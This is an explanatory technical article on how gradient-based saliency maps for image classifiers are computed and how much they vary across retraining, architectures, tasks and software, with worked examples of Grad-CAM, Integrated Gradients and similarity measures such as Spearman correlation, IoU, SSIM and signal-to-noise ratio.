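# Reproducibility and variability of gradient-based saliency explanations across models, tasks and software

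## How a saliency map is computed and what can change it

A saliency map is an array of scores, usually shown as a heatmap, for how much each part of an input mattered to a neural network's output. If a network labels a photograph "gazelle", the map gives each pixel or patch a score, and high scores mark the places the label depended on, if the method works. An attribution method computes these scores from a trained network and an input. Gradient-based attribution methods use derivatives, which are also used to train the network. They need little computation, and the simplest takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

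People use saliency maps either to check a model or to learn about the data. Someone checking a classifier of chest X-rays might use the map to see whether it relies on the lung or on a marker in the corner of the film. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) gives an example of the second use, in which a network is trained to predict from tissue samples how a patient will respond to therapy, and the map is then used to find which visual features of the tissue the prediction depends on.

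Both uses are difficult because the map for the same image can change when someone retrains the network, starts from different pretrained weights, changes the classification task or switches to another software library. Each of these changes affects a particular step of the computation.

### Weights, layers and gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A toy version with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, might compute the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, where 3 and −2 are the weights and 1 is a constant called the bias. Real networks have layers, each of which computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's results and passes them through a nonlinear function. This is most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a layer slides one small set of weights across the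 whole picture. The results form a grid called a feature map, which has high values wherever a certain pattern occurs. Later layers have more feature maps, with coarser grids.

Training usually starts with random weights and, after each small batch of labelled examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A random seed fixes the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Many projects avoid most of this work by starting with pretrained weights, which were learned earlier on another dataset, often the large photograph collection ImageNet. They keep the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, and attach a small task-specific head. The backbone may stay frozen or be trained further along with the head.

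To determine which way to shift each weight, the training software computes a gradient, the change in the error per tiny change in each weight. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus. To compute a saliency map, the software uses the same method but holds the weights fixed and computes the change in an output per tiny change in each pixel. This gradient is (3, −2) for every picture in the toy network, but in a deep network it depends on the picture, because a ReLU passes a gradient back only where its input was positive.

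*Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives an example of how gradients pass back through a ReLU. The inputs to the ReLU are 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the gradients from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Only the first input is positive, so the layer below receives gradients of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. (The slope of a ReLU at exactly zero is set by convention, and the example takes it as zero.) If slightly different weights had made the second input 0.01 instead of 0, the ReLU's output would hardly differ, but the gradient of 1.1, the largest of the four, would also pass through. Small differences between two networks can therefore cause large differences between their gradients.

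### One image, from file to heatmap

Computing a heatmap from an image file takes five steps, and each involves a choice that someone makes or leaves to the software's default.

| Step | What happens | Where choices enter |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The image becomes an array of numbers of fixed size | Size, crop, normalization, library |
| Forward pass | The trained network turns the array into outputs | Architecture, pretrained weights, random seed, task |
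| Target output | The analyst picks one number to explain | Which class, and whether its raw score or its probability |
| Attribution rule | A formula assigns scores to pixels or patches | Method, layer, baseline, noise level, number of steps, library |
| Post-processing | The scores become a picture | Sign, combination of colour channels, capping, enlargement, colour scale, library |

In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, for example, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used models that predict how authentic people find an AI-generated picture, on a scale from 0 to 100. The software resizes each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. Nearly a quarter of the resized picture lies outside that crop, so no attribution method can give it a score. Each remaining pixel has three colour values, making 150,528 numbers in total. Normalization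 then subtracts an ImageNet average from each value and divides by an ImageNet standard deviation, so zero now represents an average colour instead of black.

In the forward pass, the array goes through a frozen backbone, one of six that the two researchers tried, and then through a small head that outputs a single number, the predicted rating. All the learned weights are applied in this step. A head for another task on the same backbone would combine the same features differently and send a different gradient back through them.

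The target output is the single number that the map explains. The authenticity model has only one output, so there was no choice to make. A classifier with a thousand classes produces a thousand raw scores, called logits, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that sum to one. The analyst can explain any class, using either its logit or its probability. A class's probability also rises when the logits of other classes fall, so its gradient depends on the gradients of all the logits. Woerl and colleagues use logits because the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches zero or one.

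### The attribution rules

Write f(x) for the target output on input x, and xᵢ for one input value, such as the red intensity of one pixel. The input gradient is

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated the gradient saliency map with the linear case. If the score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and that function's weights are the gradient of the score at that image. The approximation is good only for small changes to the image. The gradient describes how the score would change if a pixel were slightly brighter, not how much of the score that pixel accounts for.

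Gradient times input partly captures how much each pixel contributes to the output. It multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, xᵢ · gᵢ(x), which in a linear model is exactly that pixel's contribution to the sum. However, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the product implicitly compares every pixel with zero. A pixel whose value is zero therefore gets a zero score no matter how the network uses it. If black is zero, a black ball on a white background always scores zero. After ImageNet-style normalization, pixels of average colour score zero instead.

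Gradients of deep networks also jump about a good deal between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad, by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages them over n noisy copies of the image:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The noise εₖ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that a σ of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a different version of the formula in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts the methods into one notation. They take the absolute value of each gradient before averaging. If a pixel's gradient is +3 on half the copies and −3 on the other half, the original formula gives it a score of 0 and the survey's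 version gives it 3.

None of this helps where the output has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-pixel network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show the problem. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although the pixel is solely responsible for the output being 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

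$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the one-pixel network with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the score comes out as 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds in general: the scores of all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues name completeness. Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points,

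$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_i\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right),$$

and completeness then serves as a check on whether m is large enough. Somewhere between 20 and 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With a single step and a baseline of zeros, the formula collapses into gradient times input.

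DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also needs a reference input but avoids the many steps. It runs the reference through the network once and records the activation of every neuron. It then passes differences from those activations backwards instead of derivatives. For a ReLU, the usual rule divides the change in output by the change in input. The final scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output. In the one-pixel network, DeepLIFT also gives the pixel a score of 1.

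Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed to that neuron's weighted sum, so the total stays constant from layer to layer. Without fixes for numerical stability, the original rules are equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. In practice, users choose from a family of rules, some of which favour positive contributions, and often apply different rules to different layers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for tissue images, therefore recommends that studies report propagation rules and parameter choices.

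Retraining a model can produce different weights that compute exactly the same function. The input gradient and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function, so their maps stay the same. DeepLIFT and LRP maps can change. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that have identical outputs on every input but receive different scores from each of these methods. Sarpong and Commey's comparison table lists both methods as immune to this problem under the methods' standard rules, but the counterexample is strong evidence against that.

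A saliency map depends heavily on the rule used to compute it. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. Comparing two maps can therefore show the effect of retraining or a change of software only if both maps use the same rule.

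### Grad-CAM, with every number shown

The methods so far carry the gradient all the way back to the pixels. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops at a convolutional layer, normally the last one, where feature maps still have a spatial layout but already stand for larger patterns such as parts of objects. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map of that layer, with Z cells. Each map gets one weight, the average over its cells of the gradient of the target output:

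$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values cut off:

$$L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Suppose the layer has just two feature maps, A¹ and A², on a 2 by 2 grid.

| Cell | A¹ | Gradient for A¹ | A² | Gradient for A² | 0.5·A¹ − 0.25·A² | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
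| Top left | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.1 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The four gradients for A¹ sum to 2 and average 0.5. Those for A² sum to −1 and average −0.25. In the top left cell the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 0 = 1, and in the top right it is 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.75, which the ReLU turns into 0. The map is brightest at the top left and dark at the top right.

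Averaging the gradients strongly affects the map in this example. If we instead multiply each activation by its own gradient and add the two maps, the top left cell gets 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, the top right 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, the bottom left 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the bottom right 0.8. The corner that was dark is now bright, and two cells now tie for brightest, although the network and the image haven't changed. HiResCAM, a published variant, drops the averaging in this way.

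Grad-CAM grew out of an older technique, class activation mapping or CAM. CAM works only for networks with a particular ending: the last layer's feature maps go through a plain spatial average, and each logit is a weighted sum of those averages,

$$f = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}.$$

Here the weights wₖ measure how much each feature map counts towards the class, so CAM uses them directly and its map is Σₖ wₖAᵏ. Networks without this ending had to be rebuilt and retrained before CAM could be used, with some loss of accuracy. Grad-CAM gets its weights from the gradient, so it needs no rebuilding. Where both methods apply, the derivative of the logit with respect to any cell of Aᵏ is wₖ/Z, so the Grad-CAM weight is also wₖ/Z. Selvaraju and colleagues write the two weights as equal, and rescaling the map for display removes the constant factor 1/Z. The maps then differ only in that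 Grad-CAM applies a ReLU.

### From scores to a picture

The raw numbers produced by an attribution rule need further processing before they can be displayed as a map. An input gradient, for example, has three values per pixel, one for each colour. Simonyan and colleagues merged these by keeping the largest absolute value. Other methods take a sum at this step, so Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, treat merging as a separate phase of the computation. For colour gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the maximum rule gives 0.5 and a plain sum gives −0.2.

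Researchers must also decide how to treat the sign of the values. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, where a dark ball on a bright ground and a bright ball on a dark ground produce gradients of opposite sign. On handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign was informative. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values from Grad-CAM because these probably belong to other classes. Re Depaolini and Hasson explain a rating, which has no other classes, so they kept the negative values and coloured them blue. In the worked example, their version would show the top right corner as fairly strong evidence for a lower rating, while standard Grad-CAM shows nothing there.

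The colour scale also affects how a map looks. A few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest, and if the brightest colour is assigned to the largest gradient, the rest of the map can look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap values at the 99th percentile. Most tools also rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, so a map of tiny scores looks as vivid as a map of large ones. Grad-CAM maps must also be enlarged to match the image. In the VGG networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image, and the smooth outlines in the published heatmaps come from interpolation.

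### Rerunning, retraining and replacing

If the saved weights, image, software and settings all stay the same, the map should stay the same. Woerl and colleagues define a saliency method as a deterministic function of the input once the trained network is given. SmoothGrad is a partial exception because it averages over noisy copies of the image and draws new noise on every run unless the user fixes the seed. The resulting error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so using four times as many halves it. Parallel hardware can also add rounding differences. A successful rerun shows that the code works as before, but not what another training run would have produced.

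Repeatability is agreement between saliency maps when the same architecture is retrained for the same task. Reproducibility is agreement between maps when the architecture, the pretrained weights or the software changes. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, use "reproducibility" only for agreement between different architectures. They tested repeatability with two separately trained copies of InceptionV3, and reproducibility by comparing InceptionV3 with DenseNet121. They acknowledge that two models need not have the same explanation, but consider some robustness desirable.

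A repeatability test covers more when more of the network is retrained. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained each model ten times but froze the backbone, so a given picture produced the same feature maps Aᵏ every time. Only the heads differed, because their starting weights and training images varied, and this changed the weights αₖ. For each trained head, the researchers also deleted feature maps whose removal lowered the prediction error on the pictures they wanted to explain. Saliency maps should agree more easily in this set-up than when the whole network is trained from scratch.

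Whether a change in the map counts as a fault depends on what the map is for. Woerl and colleagues distinguish intrinsic factors, which belong to the phenomenon under study, from extrinsic ones, which can alter the map but are unrelated to the phenomenon. In the tissue example, the real relation between cell structure and therapy outcome is intrinsic, while the architecture, the initial weights and the order of the training batches are extrinsic. A dataset can involve both kinds of factor, because the true distribution behind it is intrinsic but the biases of a particular sample are extrinsic. Their scheme does not mention software, but it is extrinsic by the same definition.

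The sorting is different for someone auditing one particular model. The auditor is studying that model's weights, including the effects of random initialization, and so cares about faithfulness, the degree to which the map reflects what the model actually uses. Two networks trained from different seeds may rely on different parts of the same image. Faithful maps of them would then disagree, as an auditor would want, but they would give conflicting answers to a pathologist looking for a property of the tissue.

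## Measuring how much two saliency maps differ

Researchers usually summarize the difference between two saliency maps as a single number, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs each and compared their Grad-CAM maps. On two common measures that both give identical maps a score of 1, the maps scored 0.87 and 0.11.

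The measures that recur in this literature are Spearman rank correlation, top-k overlap and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Studies that retrain a network many times can also use a signal-to-noise ratio or a classifier-based consistency score.

### Spearman rank correlation

To compute a Spearman correlation, rank the n pixels of each map from the lowest score to the highest. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel i, then

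$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The Spearman correlation is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Doubling every score in one map doesn't change it. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) recommends Spearman for this reason, since different attribution methods produce scores on different scales. Spearman doesn't account for the distance between pixels, so two maps don't get a higher correlation because the pixels they highlight are neighbours.

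Spearman correlation also weights every rank equally. Mitra and Gilpin (2023), in *A novel post-hoc explanation comparison metric and applications*, object to this with a list of five features, where swapping the top two gives the same score as swapping the bottom two (ρ = 0.9). Most pixels in a typical photograph are background, so a Spearman correlation over the whole image can depend mainly on the order of pixels that viewers would probably ignore.

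The analyst must also decide how to handle negative scores. For example, an analyst might compare a five-pixel map with scores (−4, −1, 0, 2, 3) with the map of their absolute values, (4, 1, 0, 2, 3).

| Pixel | Signed score | Rank | Absolute score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

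The last column sums to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. The network, image and attribution method are the same, and only the sign convention differs. Published definitions differ in this convention too. The formula in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) ranks pixels by numerical value, while *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks features by absolute value.

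The result of a well-known experiment depended on whether the maps kept their signs or were converted to absolute values. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the Integrated Gradients maps from before and after. The rank correlation stayed high with absolute values, but when signs were kept it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

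Part of the high correlation came from ties. The formula above assumes that no two pixels have the same score. When some do, software gives them their average rank and correlates the ranks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier report of this experiment, generated pairs of random positive vectors and set the same half of the entries to zero in both. The Spearman correlation exceeded 0.8, although the remaining entries were unrelated. Nearly 80 percent of a typical handwritten-digit image is black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives all those pixels a score of exactly zero. With 80 percent shared zeros, two random positive vectors correlate at about 0.98. With signed scores, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking and this inflation disappears. The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM also produces exact zeros, so Grad-CAM maps can have the same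 problem.

### Top-k overlap

Top-k overlap compares only the brightest parts of the maps. If A and B are the sets of the k highest-scoring pixels in the two maps, the Jaccard index, or intersection over union (IoU), is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

In the five-pixel example, the top two pixels are 4 and 5 in the signed map and 1 and 5 in the absolute map. The two sets share one of their three distinct pixels, so J = 1/3. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the number of shared features by k, which would give 1/2 for these sets. It also ranks features by magnitude, which would give both maps the same top two, so it measures agreement in sign separately.

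They based these choices on interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 said that explanations disagree when their top features differ, and 19 said the same of differing signs. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods were not directly comparable. These answers give some support to top-k overlap as a measure of what users care about, but the interviewees mostly discussed features such as salary and credit score, which are much more meaningful individually than single pixels.

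The measured overlap between two saliency maps depends on what share of the pixels is compared. Re Depaolini and Hasson compared Grad-CAM maps from ten heads trained on the same DenseNet161 backbone, and the average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.41 for the top 5 percent of pixels, 0.52 for the top 15 percent and 0.58 for the top 25 percent. Some of this rise is due to chance, because two random selections that each cover a fraction p of the image have an expected IoU of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.03, 0.08 and 0.14 at the three cut-offs.

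Comparing overlap scores with their chance levels can reverse the order of two results. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, stored the weights of trained networks with 8 bits instead of 32 and checked whether the explanations stayed the same. One of their methods was LIME, which uses no gradients. It hides random combinations of image segments and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. For EfficientNet-B0, the LIME maps from before and after the change in precision had a top-20-percent IoU of 0.143, when chance alone would give 0.11. Ye and Farnia's input gradients had a lower IoU of 0.061 for the top 500 pixels, which are about 1 percent of a 224 by 224 image. Chance would give 0.005 there, so the lower IoU is stronger evidence of agreement.

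Overlap scores are unstable for small regions, because a few pixels crossing the threshold can change the result a lot. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) reports this instability in an appendix for the Dice score, which is closely related to IoU, and uses Spearman correlation with absolute values instead.

### Structural similarity

SSIM was designed for comparing pictures. It slides a small window over both maps and computes, at each position,

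$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2\,c_{AB}}{C_2 + v_A + v_B},$$

where m is the mean score in the window, v the variance and c_AB the covariance between the maps. The constants C₁ and C₂ are small and prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares pattern. The final score is the average over all windows. Papers often give its range as 0 to 1, but it can fall below zero where bright spots in one map coincide with dark spots in the other.

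Where both maps are blank, all the means and variances are zero, so only the two constants remain and the formula reduces to C₁C₂/C₁C₂ = 1. Blank areas therefore count as perfect agreement. In *Evaluation and Comparison of CNN Visual Explanations for Histopathology*, Graziani, Lompech and colleagues found that different attribution methods agreed with an SSIM above 0.6 on tissue images that the network classified as tumour-free. They put this down mostly to heatmaps with low values everywhere.

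Normalization has a similar effect. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. Suppose two windows have equal means, unrelated patterns and a standard deviation of 0.1 each. Their SSIM is 0.0009/(0.02 + 0.0009), or 0.04. If each map also had one pixel outside these windows that was ten times brighter than the previous maximum, rescaling to the new maximum would shrink the standard deviations to 0.01 and raise the SSIM of the same two windows to 0.0009/0.0011, or 0.82. Capping extreme values before rescaling prevents this. Rescaling doesn't affect Spearman correlation or top-k overlap, because dividing a map by a constant doesn't change the ranking of its pixels.

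### Why smooth maps score higher

The coarse grid behind Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps can raise the agreement score between two maps by itself. Suppose one network assigns six pixels the values (10, 4, 6, 2, 3, 1) and another assigns them (4, 10, 2, 6, 1, 3). The Spearman correlation is 0.03, and the top two pixels don't overlap. Averaging each neighbouring pair turns both maps into (7, 7, 4, 4, 2, 2), so every measure gives perfect agreement. The coarse maps correctly show that the networks agree about which pairs matter, but the score has risen without any change in either network.

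Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that, for fixed patch means and non-negative covariances, the expected magnitude of the SSIM is lowest for maps with zero covariance, such as random noise. Input gradients of deep ReLU networks have noise-like statistics, so a low SSIM between two of them may reflect the method's noisiness as well as a difference between the networks.

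The results for the two ResNet50 networks show both effects. Ye and Farnia also repeated each comparison after Gaussian smoothing, which averages the maps from noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does.

| Method | SSIM | SSIM, smoothed | Top-500 IoU | Top-500 IoU, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
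| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |

Grad-CAM is more than five times as consistent as the input gradient when measured by SSIM, but less than twice as consistent when measured by overlap. Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM to Grad-CAM's concentrated, block-like patterns. The low overlap is probably also related to Grad-CAM's coarse grid. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 has 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels and the top 500 pixels fit into half a cell. If the peak moves by one cell, the overlap can drop to zero even though the two heatmaps still look similar.

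Smoothing lowered Grad-CAM's SSIM but raised its overlap, so whether it helped depends on the measure. For input gradients, both scores rose, but the smoothed map differs from the original gradient map. Ye and Farnia derived upper limits for two errors. As the noise level σ grows, the limit on how much the map depends on the training sample falls, while the limit on its distance from the original gradient rises.

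This makes it hard to rank attribution methods by their raw scores. When Rabbi and colleagues compressed MobileNetV2, the Pearson correlation between old and new maps was 0.81 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for LIME. They conclude that compression preserved the network's broad attention pattern but distorted its local attributions. The smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps could account for part of the gap, and Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest it as one reason Grad-CAM had higher overlap than LIME in their experiment. Smoothness can't explain the whole gap, because LIME reached 0.99 on DenseNet161 under the same compression. Averaging the finer maps down to Grad-CAM's grid before comparing them would help separate the effect of smoothness from the distortion of local attributions.

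### Ceilings and floors

A similarity of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what the same measure gives for maps that should agree and for unrelated maps. The upper reference value is the similarity between two runs of the attribution method on the same trained network and image. It is 1 for a deterministic method but lower for one that draws random samples. Graziani and colleagues reran LIME with 25 different seeds and found its maps particularly unstable. A difference between two networks' maps is evidence about the networks only if it is larger than the difference between reruns.

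The SSIM between maps of unrelated images can serve as a floor for judging similarity. Arun and colleagues averaged the SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the same method, and used that average to decide whether a map had changed after they randomized the network's weights. For repeatability and reproducibility, however, they set the floor at 0.5 for every method, reasoning that this is the midpoint of the scale. The SSIM formula does not make 0.5 a boundary between similar and dissimilar maps. A method that produces mostly blank maps could score above 0.5 on unrelated images, and a noisy method could score below it even when its maps do agree.

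Their ceiling is also debatable. It came from comparing separately trained networks that locate the abnormality directly, and for collapsed lungs their outputs had an SSIM of 0.976. The abnormal regions are small, so most of each output is presumably blank, and windows that are blank in both outputs score 1.

Suppose two Grad-CAM maps have an SSIM of 0.80 with a floor of 0.70, and two gradient maps have an SSIM of 0.40 with a floor of 0.05. The ceiling is 1 for both. The Grad-CAM score is (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 33 percent, of the way from floor to ceiling. The gradient score is 37 percent of the way, so the gradient maps agree slightly more by this measure, even though their SSIM is half as high.

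The right floor depends on the comparison. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise and found Spearman and SSIM values within 0.001 of zero. That floor is easy to exceed, because real maps share features that noise lacks, such as a bright centre where photographers tend to place the subject. Comparing maps of unrelated images accounts for this shared layout, but not for the similarity that comes from explaining the same image. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between image and baseline, which is the same for every network. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same digit images by pairs of random vectors and still found an average Spearman correlation of 0.42, using absolute values and leaving out the black pixels.

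### Agreement with a region drawn by a person

Many medical studies compare a saliency map with an expert's outline of the abnormality. The formulas are similar, but this comparison measures how well a map locates the abnormality, not how much two maps differ. Two networks that both rely on a marker in the corner of an X-ray can have identical maps that don't overlap the abnormality. If the top pixels of one map fill the left half of the abnormality and those of another fill the right half, each map has an IoU of 0.5 with the outline and 0 with the other map.

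Arun and colleagues averaged all the expert outlines from the training and validation images into one fixed mask and used it as the "map" for every test image. This mask would agree perfectly across any two networks because it doesn't depend on a network. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline with the share of the outline that is marked, over all thresholds. On collapsed lungs the fixed mask scored 0.142, and only one of eight saliency methods was significantly better, at 0.224. On pneumonia the mask scored 0.465, and again only that method did better, at 0.519.

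Sign and threshold choices affect these comparisons too. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), a study of heart recordings, used a model whose positive scores meant evidence of abnormality, so it flipped the sign of every map from a healthy patient before measuring the map's overlap with the expert's marks. Graziani and colleagues set their threshold so that heatmaps of tumour images covered 60 percent of the pixels on average. At that coverage, if cell nuclei fill 10 percent of an image, the IoU is at most 0.17, even when the heatmap covers all of them. The raw overlap would be hard to interpret on its own, but they also computed it for a network with random weights, and the trained network's maps overlapped the nuclei no more strongly.

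## Training the same network again

Training the same architecture twice on the same data usually produces two different sets of weights with almost the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the data about equally well but relate the inputs to the outputs differently. The saliency maps of two such networks can differ even for an image that both classify correctly.

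### Same outputs, different gradients

Suppose two pixels are equally bright in every image of a dataset, and a linear network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained to output this brightness. Any two weights that sum to 1 solve the task. Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, because the pixels are equal, so the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its random starting value. A network that starts at (0.5, −0.3) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). The two networks give the same output for every image in the dataset, but one has its larger gradient at the first pixel and the other at the second.

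Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and a network may recognize a dog from its ears, muzzle or coat.

Gradients can also differ between functions that are almost identical. Adding 0.01 sin(100x) to an output changes it by at most 0.01, but changes its slope by cos(100x), which can be as large as 1. Ordinary training penalizes wrong outputs but doesn't directly constrain slopes. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average the gradient over many points, which largely cancels such ripples but doesn't help with redundant pixels. In the two-pixel example, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero still splits the credit 90 to 10 for one network and 20 to 80 for the other.

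### Signal and noise across 30 networks

Woerl and colleagues describe training as a function T that turns the initial weights θ₀ and the dataset D into trained weights, θ = T(θ₀, D). The initial weights are random, and so is T, because it includes choices such as the order of the batches. For a fixed image x, the saliency map S(x) is therefore a random quantity, with a mean and a variance at each pixel:

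$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S_{f_\theta}(x)\big], \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[(S_{f_\theta}(x) - \mu(x))^2\big].$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the size of the mean map with the size of the standard deviation,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2},$$

where ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gradients (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) from the example have a mean of (0.55, 0.45) and a standard deviation of 0.35 at each pixel, so their SNR is about 1.4.

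For each setting in the main experiment, the researchers trained 30 networks from random initial weights. They used two datasets: CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, here at 128 by 128 pixels. The 30 ResNet18 networks reached validation accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 percent. The table gives the SNR averaged over validation images. It includes SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to the output on average when added to different combinations of the other inputs.

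| Method | VGG19, Imagenette | ResNet18, Imagenette | ResNet101, Imagenette | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.555 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.742 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.789 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.628 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.365 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.772 |
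| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 | 1.112 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 | 1.593 |

For the input gradient of ResNet18 on Imagenette, the noise is 70 percent larger than the signal. Woerl and colleagues got only slightly better results with Integrated Gradients, whether or not they applied SmoothGrad on top of it. One would expect this if ripples caused part of the variation and redundant features the rest.

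The SNR can be used to estimate how similar the maps from two independently trained networks will be. The expected dot product of the maps is ‖μ‖², and the expected squared length of each is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², so their cosine similarity is roughly SNR²/(1 + SNR²). A value of 1 would mean the maps are identical up to scale. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, the formula gives about 0.26 for input gradients, 0.13 for SHAP and 0.85 for last-layer Grad-CAM.

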